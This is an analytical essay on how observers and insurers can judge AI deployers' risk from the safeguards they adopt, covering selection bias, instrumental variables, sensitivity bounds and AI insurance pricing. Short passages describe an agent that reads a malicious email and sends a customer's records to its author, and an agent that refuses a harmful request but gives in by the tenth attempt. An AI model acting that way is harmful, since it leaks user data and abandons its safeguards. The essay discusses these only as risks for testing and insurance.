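Many firms adopt safeguards after an incident, rather than before one as in the discussion so far. OpenAI's September pause, for instance, followed a containment failure.

Now suppose that 100 deployers are identical, and that 20 of them have an incident this year through bad luck. Twelve of those 20 then buy a safeguard, and so do eight of the other 80. In a December survey, each firm reports whether it has the safeguard and whether it had an incident during the year. Of the 20 firms with the safeguard, 60% report an incident, compared with 10% of the 80 without it. The safeguard could not have caused or prevented any of these incidents, because no firm had it at the time.

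Following the twelve unlucky firms into the next year can lead to the opposite mistake. Even with a useless safeguard, only 20% of them will have another incident if their luck returns to normal. A vendor could then credit the safeguard with cutting their incident rate from 100% to 20%.

An observer who knows when each firm bought can avoid the first error by counting only later incidents. Avoiding the second also requires a comparison group of equally unlucky firms that didn't buy. In reality, an incident also partly reflects exposure, so firms that buy after one may be more exposed than average, which brings back the problem of the hidden trait.

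### Finding more by looking harder

A safeguard often includes logs, alerts or staff who investigate odd behaviour, so adopters may notice incidents that other firms miss. Suppose that adopters in the first example detect 90% of their incidents and non-adopters detect 50%. The recorded rates are then

adopters: 17% × 90% = 15.3%

non-adopters: 16% × 50% = 8%

Adopters now appear almost twice as dangerous as non-adopters, although the true rates are nearly equal. The safeguard would have to remove about 74% of the adopters' risk, instead of half, to make the two recorded rates equal. A measure that improved detection but prevented nothing would make every firm that bought it look worse.

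This distortion shrinks when someone other than the firm counts the harm. A deployer may never notice that its chatbot gave bad advice, but it will hear about a lawsuit or a missing payment. But lawsuits are rarer than internal alerts, so an observer who relies on them needs data from more firms or more years.

### Taking more risk once protected

Firms may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. Suppose a deployer installs a filter that halves the chance of an error in each payment its AI agent makes, then lets the agent make twice as many payments. On average, the agent will make as many errors as before. Economists call this *offsetting behaviour*. The taxi passenger who hopes that an unbelted driver takes extra care is relying on the same effect in reverse.

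Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to separate offsetting from selection by following individual drivers. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State about the cars they owned between 1992 and 1996 and matched the answers to accident records. During those years, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to choose both devices, yet neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers used the extra protection to make faster trips.

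Their evidence for selection is better than their evidence for offsetting. They had no data on how fast anyone drove, and only 16 of the 646 accidents in the original sample caused an evident injury or worse. They estimate that airbags reduced the probability of such an injury by about 20%, but the margin of error runs from a reduction of roughly 70% to an increase of almost 30%. Government engineers had predicted 20% fewer injuries and up to 40% fewer deaths. The results are therefore consistent with both complete offsetting and no offsetting.

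Twenty years later, two of the same researchers had much more data. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied systems that brake automatically or warn a driver who drifts out of lane. It used records of every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and compared versions of the same model. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got the systems in 2015, the middle version got them in 2018, and the cheapest didn't get them during the study. This comparison reduces the problem of selection, as long as drivers didn't switch to a more expensive version just to get the systems. The buyers' ages and incomes changed little when the systems arrived, which supports that assumption.

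The systems reduced single-car accidents by 14% and multi-car accidents by 11%. Fatal single-car accidents fell by about a third. These figures already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took, so those risks can't have cancelled the benefit. Unreported crashes might distort the figures for minor accidents, but not those for fatal ones.

Whether offsetting counts as a bias depends on the question. An insurer that covers a deployer's total losses needs to know the filter's effect after the deployer has changed its behaviour, while an engineer choosing between two filters needs to know the effect on each payment. If the deployer's customers benefit from the extra payments, the filter may have been worth buying even though the number of errors stayed the same.

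### What 993 Israeli firms reported

In cybersecurity, firms with more protection often report more attacks, apparently because of selection, late purchases and better detection. Gandal, Moore, Riordan and Barnir tried to overcome these problems by using a mandatory official survey of Israeli firms. They first presented their paper as *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (2022) and later revised it as *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*.

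The survey went to 2,500 businesses with more than ten employees, and 2,020 replied. The questions covered which of 20 precautions each business used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the previous twelve months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew about a set of government security instructions from June 2017. On average, these firms used 15 of the 20 precautions, and 46% had handled an attack.

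In the revised version, Gandal and colleagues found that among firms with similar revenue, staff numbers, industry and internet use, each additional precaution went with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident. Firms with all six of the precautions they considered basic, such as strong passwords, up-to-date software and two-factor authentication, were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report one. The researchers attribute this to firms that bought protection after an attack and to firms that were attractive targets. They mention similar results from American hospitals, including a study in which more security spending went with more breaches. When Kwon and Johnson separated spending before a breach from spending after it, they found that hospitals that had invested early were less likely to suffer a later breach.

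The Israeli survey didn't ask when firms had bought their precautions, so Gandal and colleagues used an *instrument*. An instrument is something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with the outcome. Researchers can then ignore the firms' own reasons for adopting and compare firms with and without the instrument:

effect of the measure = difference in incidents ÷ difference in adoption

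Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the government's instructions, as 384 of the 993 firms did. The government had issued the instructions at least two years before the period the survey covered, so these firms had probably taken their precautions in time to prevent incidents in that period. After adjustment for size, industry and other factors, these firms were 15.4 percentage points more likely than the others to have all six basic precautions. The researchers' estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 0.154 gives about 38, so the six precautions appear to lower the chance of an incident by about 38 points.

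| Version | Precautions | Kind of firm | Chance of an incident without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Four basic ones | Large, high revenue, little internet presence | 69% | 21% |
| 2022 | Four basic ones | Large, high revenue, highest risk | 94% | 70% |
| Revised | Six basic ones | Large, high revenue, sells online and uses cloud services | 80% | 42% |

The change of sign is striking, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The margin of error on the 38-point reduction runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The outcome measure is also odd, because the survey counted failed attacks as incidents. A firm that blocked every attack could still report an incident, and only about a tenth of the firms with incidents said they had suffered harm.

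### Is vigilance a good instrument?

Gandal and colleagues interpret a "yes" as a sign that a firm is vigilant about attacks, and don't think firms followed all 140 pages of the instructions. They argue that vigilance is as good as random among firms that look alike, and that it affects incidents only by leading firms to take precautions.

The second claim is hard to accept because a vigilant firm might also train its staff to recognise fake invoices, choose its suppliers more carefully and investigate alerts sooner. When the analysis covers only the six basic precautions, the other fourteen in the survey are another way that vigilance could affect incidents. Firms with all six used 18 of the twenty precautions on average, while the rest used 13. The calculation attributes the whole effect of vigilance to the six. If half of the 5.8-point difference in incidents came from other sources, the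 effect of the six would be 19 points instead of 38.

One of the study's comparisons fits this objection. Among firms that had all six precautions, 47% of those that had implemented the instructions reported an incident, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues attribute the gap to timing, since some firms in the second group probably added their precautions after an attack. But the gap would also appear if more vigilant firms were more likely to implement the instructions and also protected themselves in other ways.

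Other errors would make the instructions look less useful than they were. A firm may have implemented them because of an attack, and, as the 2022 version points out, firms that invest little in security may not notice attacks. Gandal and colleagues therefore expect the true benefit to be larger than their estimate. They may be right, but they can't measure the errors in either direction, so nobody can say which are larger. The study is good evidence that the raw link is misleading and that vigilant firms have fewer incidents, but much weaker evidence about what six precautions would do for a firm that isn't vigilant.

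Convincing instruments are rare in other fields too. Researchers studying whether Catholic schools improve their pupils' results had used families' religion and their distance from the nearest Catholic school as instruments. *An Evaluation of Instrumental Variable Strategies* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2002) raised doubts about the validity of all these instruments. For example, families near a Catholic school are more likely to live in a city, which may affect a child's education in other ways.

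Inviting participants at random avoids the difficulty. The University of Illinois did this with its employee wellness programme, so an invitation had no connection with an employee's health or habits. An insurer or a government could offer free audits to randomly chosen deployers and compare all the deployers it invited with all those it didn't.

### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Without a lottery or a good instrument, researchers can still ask how much hidden selection would explain a result away. In *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) proposed using measured traits as a guide to unmeasured ones. They used a survey that began with 24,599 American pupils in 1988, and concentrated on about 1,000 who had attended Catholic schools in eighth grade. In this group, 98% of the pupils who went on to Catholic high schools graduated, compared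 with 88% of those who moved to public ones.

Adjusting for family background, earlier test scores and many other factors reduced the 10-point gap to 8. Altonji and colleagues reduced it to 5 by assuming that hidden traits were as closely tied to the choice of school as the measured ones. They think hidden selection is probably weaker than that, so they treat 5 and 8 points as the lower and upper limits of the real effect. Hidden selection would have to be 3.55 times as strong as measured selection to explain the whole effect. For university attendance, the ratio was only 1.43, and assuming equal selection reduced the estimated effect from 15 points to 2 or 3. A modest amount of hidden selection could account for the entire effect on maths scores.

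Many economists use a quicker check. They add control variables, see that the estimate barely moves, and conclude that hidden traits don't matter much. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows that this can be a mistake, because an estimate will also barely move if the controls are irrelevant. What matters is how much of the variation in outcomes the controls explain. If hidden and measured selection are equally strong, and some further conditions hold, then

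adjusted effect = effect with controls + change when adding controls × (variation left to explain ÷ variation the controls explained)

Suppose certified deployers have an incident rate 10 percentage points lower than others, or 8 points lower after adjusting for size and industry. Suppose also that all relevant traits of the firms would together explain 30% of the variation in incidents. If adding size and industry raised the explained share from 5% to 25%, the estimated effect after also correcting for hidden traits is −8 + 2 × (5 ÷ 20) = −7.5 points. If it raised the share only from 5% to 10%, the estimate is −8 + 2 × (20 ÷ 5) = 0. Adjusting for size and industry shrinks the difference by 2 points in both cases, but in the second case hidden traits could explain all of the remaining 8 points.

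Oster tested the method on data about education and wages, constructed so that the true effect was known. Her bounds included the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for the ordinary margin of error. She also suggested a standard for deciding how much variation is left to explain. Only about 45% of the non-randomised results she examined in leading journals would hold up under it.

Later work makes these bounds less reassuring, especially for an observer who wants to know whether adoption is good or bad news. Masten and Poirier (2022), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, prove that, on Oster's measure, hidden selection no stronger than measured selection can always reverse the sign of an effect, unless the researcher limits how large the bias may be. Reversing the sign can take much weaker hidden selection than reducing the effect to exactly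 zero, because the bias can jump from one side of zero to the other. In a study of social clubs and the rise of the Nazi party, hidden selection would have to be 32 times as strong as measured selection to make the effect zero, but only 0.586 times as strong to reverse its sign.

The measure is also easy to misread. A hidden trait with ten times the measured trait's links to both adoption and harm still counts as "equal" selection, because the measure divides one ratio by the other. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, avoid this by asking how much of the remaining variation in adoption and in outcomes a hidden trait would have to explain to change the conclusion. All of these methods show how strong a hidden trait would have to be, but none can rule one out, so somebody who knows the industry has to judge whether a trait that strong is plausible.

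### Why nine developers are too few

The Future of Life Institute graded nine leading AI developers on 37 indicators, but nine companies are too few for a bounding exercise that uses all this detail. Adoption and any seven other indicators that don't duplicate one another will fit the companies' incident rates perfectly, even if the indicators are irrelevant. With no variation left to explain, Oster's formula would show no bias, but only because there are so few companies.

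The indicators also violate the assumptions of Altonji and colleagues' method, which requires that the measured traits resemble a random draw from all the traits that matter, and that there be many of them with none dominant. The institute chose indicators that outsiders could see. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey. The other four (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) might differ from those five in ways that affect both adoption and harm. A single trait, such as company size or country of operation, could also easily dominate the others.

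Chance can produce a misleading result even without hidden differences between firms. Suppose five of the nine developers adopt a measure, and four of the nine later have a serious incident. If three of those incidents happen at the four non-adopters, the incident rates are 75% for non-adopters and 20% for adopters. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction one time in six.

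Observers could collect far more data on each developer, for example by testing its model in thousands of conversations, but they would still have only nine adoption decisions. Strezhnev shows that the usual calculations go wrong with data like this. In a study of how rising seas affect Americans' views on climate policy, everyone in a county had the same exposure to the sea. Most of the disagreement was between people in the same county, which a hidden trait of the county can't explain. Correcting for this made the result more robust. To cancel it, a hidden trait would have to explain 12.7% of the remaining variation in both exposure and opinion, instead of 7.4%. But the correction doesn't increase the number of counties, so a similar correction for developers would still leave only nine adoption decisions to compare.

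Deployers are a better subject than developers, because thousands of firms use AI for similar work. If enough of them reported incidents in the same way, an observer might learn something useful about certificates and safeguards from bounds. For developers, an observer learns more from the details of each case, such as the test results behind a delayed release.

### When the hidden trait is what the observer wants to find

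Firms' hidden traits make it harder to tell whether a safety measure works, but an insurer or customer may look at adoption only because it can reveal those traits. The example of the 100 deployers shows how the same choice can lead to different answers to three questions.

| Question | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an incident this year? | 17% | 16% |
| How likely would one be without the safeguard? | 34% | 16% |
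| How likely would one be with the safeguard? | 17% | 8% |

An insurer setting this year's premium needs only the first row, provided the incident counts are correct. It should charge adopters and non-adopters about the same. The Israeli firms with more precautions reported more incidents, so an insurer that knew nothing else about them would have had some reason to expect more incidents from them. Past attacks would probably be a better guide, since firms took some of the precautions in response to those attacks.

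An observer interested in underlying risk needs the second row. Adoption indicates much higher underlying risk here, because adopters would have more than twice as many incidents as non-adopters if nobody had the safeguard. But the observer can't see the 34% directly and has to calculate it from the 17%, which requires knowing that the safeguard halves risk. So even when the hidden trait is exactly what the observer wants to measure, they can't measure it without causal evidence about the safeguard.

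A regulator deciding whether to require the safeguard should compare the rows. Requiring it would cut incidents among the 50 non-adopters from eight a year to four. The nearly equal rates in the first row do not show this reduction.

A further difficulty is that an observer looking for careful firms may find exposed ones instead. The vigilance that weakens the Israeli instrument is something an insurer would want to detect. Firms that had implemented the government's instructions had an incident rate of 42%, compared with 49% for the others. But the firms reported this in a confidential government survey, with no discount to gain. If insurers had offered a discount for answering yes, many more firms would probably have done so.

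### When a rule or reward changes who adopts

A pattern that predicts well can stop doing so as soon as somebody acts on it. Suppose that a certificate has no effect on risk, and that 20% of the 50 more exposed deployers hold it, while 80% of the 50 less exposed ones do. Certified firms have an incident rate of 16%, compared with 34% for the rest. An insurer notices this and offers certified firms a large discount. The rest of the more exposed firms then get certified, and the rate among certified firms rises to 27%. The number of incidents hasn't changed, but the insurer is now charging 90 of the 100 firms a premium based on a rate of 16%.

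A rule can make the pattern fail in the other direction. If the government required the working safeguard from the first example, the average rate among firms with it would fall from 17% to 12.5%, because the firms adopting it under the rule are mostly less exposed. An insurer that kept basing its prices on the 17% rate would overcharge.

Even a correct estimate of the safeguard's effect on volunteers may not apply to the firms that the rule compels. The safeguard lowered the volunteers' rate by 17 points, from 34% to 17%, but it would lower the compelled firms' rate by only 8 points, from 16% to 8%. A regulator who expected another 17-point drop would expect more than twice the real benefit. The proportional effect is the same for both groups in this example, since the safeguard halves every firm's risk, but it might differ if the compelled firms installed the safeguard and then ignored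 its alerts.

The United States is about to make a similar change with cars. By autumn 2029, manufacturers must equip all new cars and light trucks with automatic emergency braking that meets a new federal standard. Maheshri and colleagues studied cars whose makers had chosen to offer such systems and whose buyers had chosen versions with them. They found that the benefit varied little with the type of car or the driving conditions, which is some reason to expect it among other drivers too. But the standard is so demanding that no system on the market met it when they wrote, so both the systems and the group of drivers who have them will change at the same time.

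## How insurers of AI systems test risk directly

An insurer can screen a firm for risk rather than infer the risk from the safety measures the firm chooses to display. It can offer a choice of policies, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, or question the firm, test its system and watch the system at work. Firms can game all of these methods, though some are much harder to game than others.

### Why one price won't work for AI agents

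In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues expect adverse selection to be a serious problem in insuring AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human oversight. Customers know far more than insurers about how well they control their agents, so if insurers charged everyone the same price, responsible firms would tend to drop out. Trout works for AIUC, which maintains the AIUC-1 certificate, so he has a commercial interest in insurers testing AI more closely.

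Two voice agents that give financial advice may look identical on an insurance application even if only one filters its answers and passes hard cases to staff. Safeguards do seem to differ this much. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models of similar ability and age, some models produced far more of it than others. But adverse selection also requires firms to know how their own safeguards compare, and the experiment didn't test that.

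Most insurers don't yet price AI risk separately. In March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents came from older policies, such as cyber and general liability, that don't mention AI but cover its risks. Holding such a policy reveals nothing about how a firm uses AI. Many insurers are now excluding AI risks. Since January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, has offered insurers a form that removes generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers have filed their own versions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

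A firm that loses its AI cover in this way has to decide whether to buy it back, and this choice allows for selection in a way that the old policies did not. Specialist policies pay up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues estimate is a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest deployments will need. They are also expensive and often narrow in what they cover.

### What a choice of deductible reveals

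A deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. Suppose an accident costs 100, and each year a safe deployer has a 5% chance of one and a risky deployer has a 20% chance. The insurer offers full cover, with a discount of 5 a year for any customer that accepts a deductible of 40. The deductible costs the safe deployer an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2 a year and the risky deployer 8. If both care only about expected costs, the safe deployer takes the discount and the risky one keeps full cover.

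Offering firms a choice between full cover and a cheaper policy with a deductible is harder to game than asking them about safety, because a risky firm that imitates a safe one loses 3 a year. But competition can undermine this. The deductible policy costs the insurer only 0.05 × 60 = 3 a year if only safe firms buy it, while full cover for the risky firm costs 20. Rivals will therefore cut the price of the deductible policy, and once the discount passes 8, the risky firm will buy it too. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, customers chose different policies because they disliked risk, but a large company that can absorb a loss of 40 may not mind it much.

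An overconfident start-up will also happily accept a large deductible, and a start-up with no money may accept one that it could never pay.

### Asking and testing

Questionnaires are cheap, and some of the most useful questions are simple, such as whether an agent recommends payments or makes them, whether it deals with the public, and who in the firm is responsible for its mistakes. But applicants often answer incorrectly, by accident or on purpose, and a yearly questionnaire misses changes during the year.

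It is harder to fake answers in an interview than on a form. Trout and colleagues suggest asking the person in charge to explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of the following: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages or make important changes. An agent that could do all three might read a malicious email and then send a customer's records to its author.

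Some evidence suggests that insurers haven't been asking enough. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, whose respondents were almost all underwriters, nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The comparison is loose, since "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and underwriters may have turned away the worst applicants.

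Technical tests don't rely on the applicant's word.

| Test | What the testers do | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give many systems the same standard tasks | Roughly how the system compares with others |
| Performance evaluation | Run the agent on realistic versions of its own job | How often it fails in normal use |
| Red teaming | Try to make the agent misbehave | How bad a failure could be |
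| Chaos testing | Feed false data into one part of a system of several agents | Whether one failure spreads to the rest |

A firm could still submit an unusually cautious version of its agent and loosen the settings after the test, or train the agent on tasks like the ones it expects in the test. Short tests can also miss problems, because an agent that refuses a harmful request at first may give in by the tenth attempt. Repeated tests of the version customers use would catch more of these problems. Testers also find more when the firm gives them deeper access, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less to firms that grant it. A firm's refusal to grant deeper access is weak evidence of risk, since a careful firm may be protecting its customers' data.

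### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues set out a rough formula for using these results:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, which insurers can estimate from past claims and red teaming. They get the probability of an incident from performance evaluations. Exposure is how much the firm uses the agent. The next three terms adjust for the system's safeguards, the industry, and the chance that one fault will affect many customers at once.

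For example, suppose an agent handles 100,000 requests a year, one in 20,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $10,000. Expected claims are $50,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in finance and 1.1 for shared risk. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $73,000. If weak safeguards raised the first multiplier to 1.2, the premium would be $110,000.

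That difference gives firms a reason to improve their safeguards. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. But an insurer has to avoid counting the same safeguard twice. A good filter already lowers the failure rate in the tests, so a further discount for having the filter may be too generous.

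Rare failures are also difficult to measure. If an agent passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the agent in the example would produce 300 claims a year instead of five. The insurer would need about 60,000 tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that the agent would produce no more than five claims a year. Automated testing might make that affordable, but the results would be useful only if the tests resembled the agent's real work.

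Testing has an advantage over claims records because it measures one system as it is now, whereas the records average together agents that share a model but have very different safeguards.

### What AIUC-1 certifies

A certificate can spare each insurer from repeating the same tests. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The four differ most in how specific they are. ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact, and requires organisations only to define and document their own checks. AIUC-1 prescribes particular safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that compare answers with source material, and requires the AI agent to pass outside tests.

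Trout and colleagues liken this to checking how quickly a car stops instead of whether it has brakes. Of the four, only AIUC-1 sets minimum scores. It requires new tests every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard just as often. This keeps the standard current but makes it burdensome, and two firms that earned the certificate a year apart may have met different requirements.

An insurer would learn more from the scores than from the certificate, because an agent that barely passed and one that passed easily get the same certificate. The insurer would also need to know what the agent does, because a certified agent that trades shares can lose far more money than one that summarises documents.

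Unlike TRUSTe, an insurer that relies on a lenient certificate has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to demand a stricter one. No insurer yet has enough claims history to show whether agents with AIUC-1 certificates cause smaller losses than similar agents without them.

### Watching the agent and withholding the payout

Some car insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who let a device record their driving. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an earlier article by the same lead author, cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who were offered such a deal. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, so accepting was evidence of lower risk even before the device recorded any data. Those who accepted then became 30% safer.

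The companies that supply the models behind AI agents already hold much of the relevant data. They can see whether a firm has switched off the content filter, how often the filter blocks a request, and how often an agent moves money or changes records. A firm could evade this monitoring by sending its riskiest work through another supplier, so the insurer needs to know about every system the firm uses.

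An insurer can also refuse to pay if the firm has let its safeguards lapse. Some cyber policies already have this condition for security certificates. The condition encourages firms to keep their safeguards, and it can also change which firms buy cover. Suppose a careful firm has a 5% chance of losing 100, a careless one has a 10% chance, and each would pay 20% more than its expected payout. Cover without the condition is worth 6 to the careful firm and 12 to the careless one, so the careless firm is keener to buy it.

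Now suppose the policy pays only if the safeguards were running. The careless firm expects to switch its own off, and the insurer would discover this in 60% of claims, so the policy is worth only 4.8 to that firm. At a premium of 5.5, only the careful firm buys the policy, and the premium covers that firm's expected claims of 5. If the insurer would discover the lapse in only half of claims, the policy would be worth 6 to the careless firm, which would buy it too.

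The condition therefore depends on good records. Without logs of what the agent did, the insurer must rely mostly on the firm's own account, and a careless firm could switch its safeguards back on before anyone investigates. The insurer can also abuse the condition by refusing valid claims over trivial lapses. The policy then loses its value to careful firms, and people the agent harmed may go unpaid.

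### Pricing each job from its log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, take monitoring further and price each job an agent does. Their software reads the agent's log and scores every action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, and three other features. The score for how hard an action is to undo multiplies the others, so reading a file, which leaves nothing to undo, counts as no risk. They then use a formula to turn the scores into a chance of failure, and use the customer's circumstances to turn that into an expected loss.

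In one example, an agent fixes a fault in how a program reads dates and then changes a live database. The database change raises the estimated chance of failure from 5.9% to 22.6%, and a final harmless check lowers it to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. The premium is higher, at $12,324, because it includes a charge for unusually large losses. An insurer watching the log could also require a person to approve the database change before the agent makes it.

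Xu and colleagues tested the idea on 25,000 simulated jobs of four kinds. Their assumptions about claims show why a flat price fails.

| Kind of work | Expected claims per job | Gain or loss from a flat price of $19,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | $75,200 | Pays $55,300 too little |
| Coding | $2,900 | Pays $17,000 too much |
| Web and customer support | $1,300 | Pays $18,600 too much |
| Documents | $300 | Pays $19,600 too much |

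The flat price is the average of the four. In the simulation, low-risk customers leave, so financial customers make up a growing share of the rest, and the premium rises towards the cost of insuring financial work.

The direction of this result is believable, but its size depends on extreme assumptions. The simulation gives each financial job a 15% chance of a claim averaging about $500,000, and few firms would use an agent like that, with or without insurance. An insurer could also tell these four groups apart without logs by asking what the agent does, which could remove much of the subsidy.

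In the simulation, pricing from logs reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569. The simulation again makes the method look better than it is, because Xu and colleagues generated the artificial logs from each job's true risk. The score was much less informative on 5,000 real logs from coding agents. Given one failed task and one successful task, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

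They also applied the method to 1,000 real coding logs, with losses assigned by their own rules rather than taken from claims. Stepping in before the riskiest actions, which affected 19% of jobs, cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Accurate prices alone didn't reduce those losses. An expert who checked 300 of the jobs accepted the labels on 295, which suggests that the rules are sensible but can't show that the losses would occur.

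Even with better information and a modest charge for extreme losses, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and costs in only 24% of simulations. A larger charge raised this to 80% but drove customers away. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should cover agents only in defined roles with limited permissions, because insurers have no comparable history for pricing an agent that might do anything. Customers could also manipulate their premiums, for instance by restarting an agent just before a risky action to clear its record. Xu and colleagues would keep charging for the risk recorded before the restart.

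### Lessons from cyber insurance

Many cyber insurers already test risk directly by scanning customers' systems continuously. The industry began with questionnaires, but these soon went out of date. Trout and colleagues think the closer attention helps insurers. They compare the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by the share of premiums each paid out in claims. The gap between the five groups with the lowest shares and the five with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues attribute the wider gap partly to better selection of customers and stricter security requirements.

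This is weaker evidence than it looks, because sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and the worst even if they differ only in luck, and luck matters more in a year of large losses. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But safer businesses may have been more likely to buy insurance and to qualify for it.

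Competition can also weaken screening, because an insurer that insists on a tedious security check may lose customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could have reduced the surge in ransomware attacks by requiring multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, much earlier. They want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to impose minimum requirements, since any insurer that imposed them alone would risk losing customers.

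### Whose safety work is it?

Even an accurate account of what a deployer spends on safety can mislead, because the company that supplies its model may have done the work already. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing deployers. Both sides can pay for extra safety training, which Tsoy measures by the number of training examples. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one deployer's business, so n of them are worth only n^ρ of the deployer's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A deployer then collects

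k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

where k_m is the total that it finds worth having. Suppose that k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5.

| Provider's examples | What they are worth to the deployer | Deployer's own examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The deployer that does nothing has the safest system. In the first two rows, one deployer does four times as much as the other, but their results are the same.

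The provider in the model doesn't pay for accidents. It invests in safety because deployers will pay more for a safer AI model, but it captures only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry. If it has enough deployers to sell to, it can still invest so much that they have no reason to add safety measures of their own.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the two kinds of training can replace each other. But a provider can't replace some of a deployer's precautions, such as requiring a manager to approve every payment over $10,000, so the provider's work doesn't excuse a deployer that neglects them. For safety training, though, an observer should compare deployers that use the same model, or test the finished system.

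An insurer may have to separate the deployer's contribution to risk from the underlying model's. Three providers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that the underlying model causes. To apply the exclusion, an investigator might run the same request on the model without the deployer's additions and see whether it makes the same mistake. A deployer's premium would then mainly reflect its own work, so a low premium wouldn't show that the underlying model was safe.

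### When cover is compulsory

A government could stop safe firms from leaving the market by making insurance compulsory. In the earlier example of five customers with expected losses from 10 to 50, all five would stay insured, but no one could then infer a customer's risk from the fact that it had insurance.

The price could still be informative. If insurers charged each of the five its own expected loss, an observer could rank their risk perfectly from their premiums, whereas a flat premium of 30 would reveal nothing. Real premiums would be harder to interpret, because they also depend on a firm's size, its industry and how much cover it buys. Insurers entering a new market sometimes charge too little to win customers and collect data. And if a firm insures itself through a subsidiary, known as a captive, the premium isn't an outsider's judgement. If every insurer refused to cover a firm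 after testing its system, that would also be informative.

If every deployer must install a filter, having one doesn't show which firms are safer. Observers can still learn a lot from testing the filters if, for example, one firm's stops 95% of attacks and another's stops 60%. A regulator could help observers compare firms by requiring each firm to publish its test results.

### Can insurers judge frontier developers?

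Trout argues that the developers of the most advanced models are unlikely to buy enough insurance unless they have to. Founders of technology start-ups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and such people buy less cover than they should. The fastest-moving developer may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. If so, the more cautious developers would choose to insure, while those that most needed an outsider's judgement would avoid it.

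Insurers would bring some strengths to assessing AI risk. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. Specialist insurers assess risk especially well. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs its own engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the findings.

Nuclear insurers also priced the risk of a catastrophe with very little data. Trout and colleagues report that the insurers estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right. A government report from the same period had estimated one in every 20,000 years. This is encouraging for AI, but a reactor changes little over decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months.

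Trout finds that insurers price risks fairly well when they know what might go wrong, even if they don't know how likely it is. They do badly with dangers that nobody has thought of. They were unprepared for the 11 September 2001 attacks and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, as were governments and markets. Insurers also struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, and with deliberate misuse by criminals. A liability insurer can sometimes save money by helping its client avoid blame instead of preventing harm, for example by hiring lawyers who hide damaging evidence. Trout thinks that strict, clear liability would make this less tempting.

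With ordinary new risks, insurers can sell small policies and learn from the claims. That doesn't work for catastrophes, so they usually leave the market, as they did with terrorism after 2001. Trout therefore proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, from a single specialised insurer, with no captives allowed. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, which its customers own. The developers would then pay for one another's accidents, and they have the expertise to spot a rival's poor safety work. But outsiders would have only one assessment of each developer's risk, and it would come from an insurer the developers owned.

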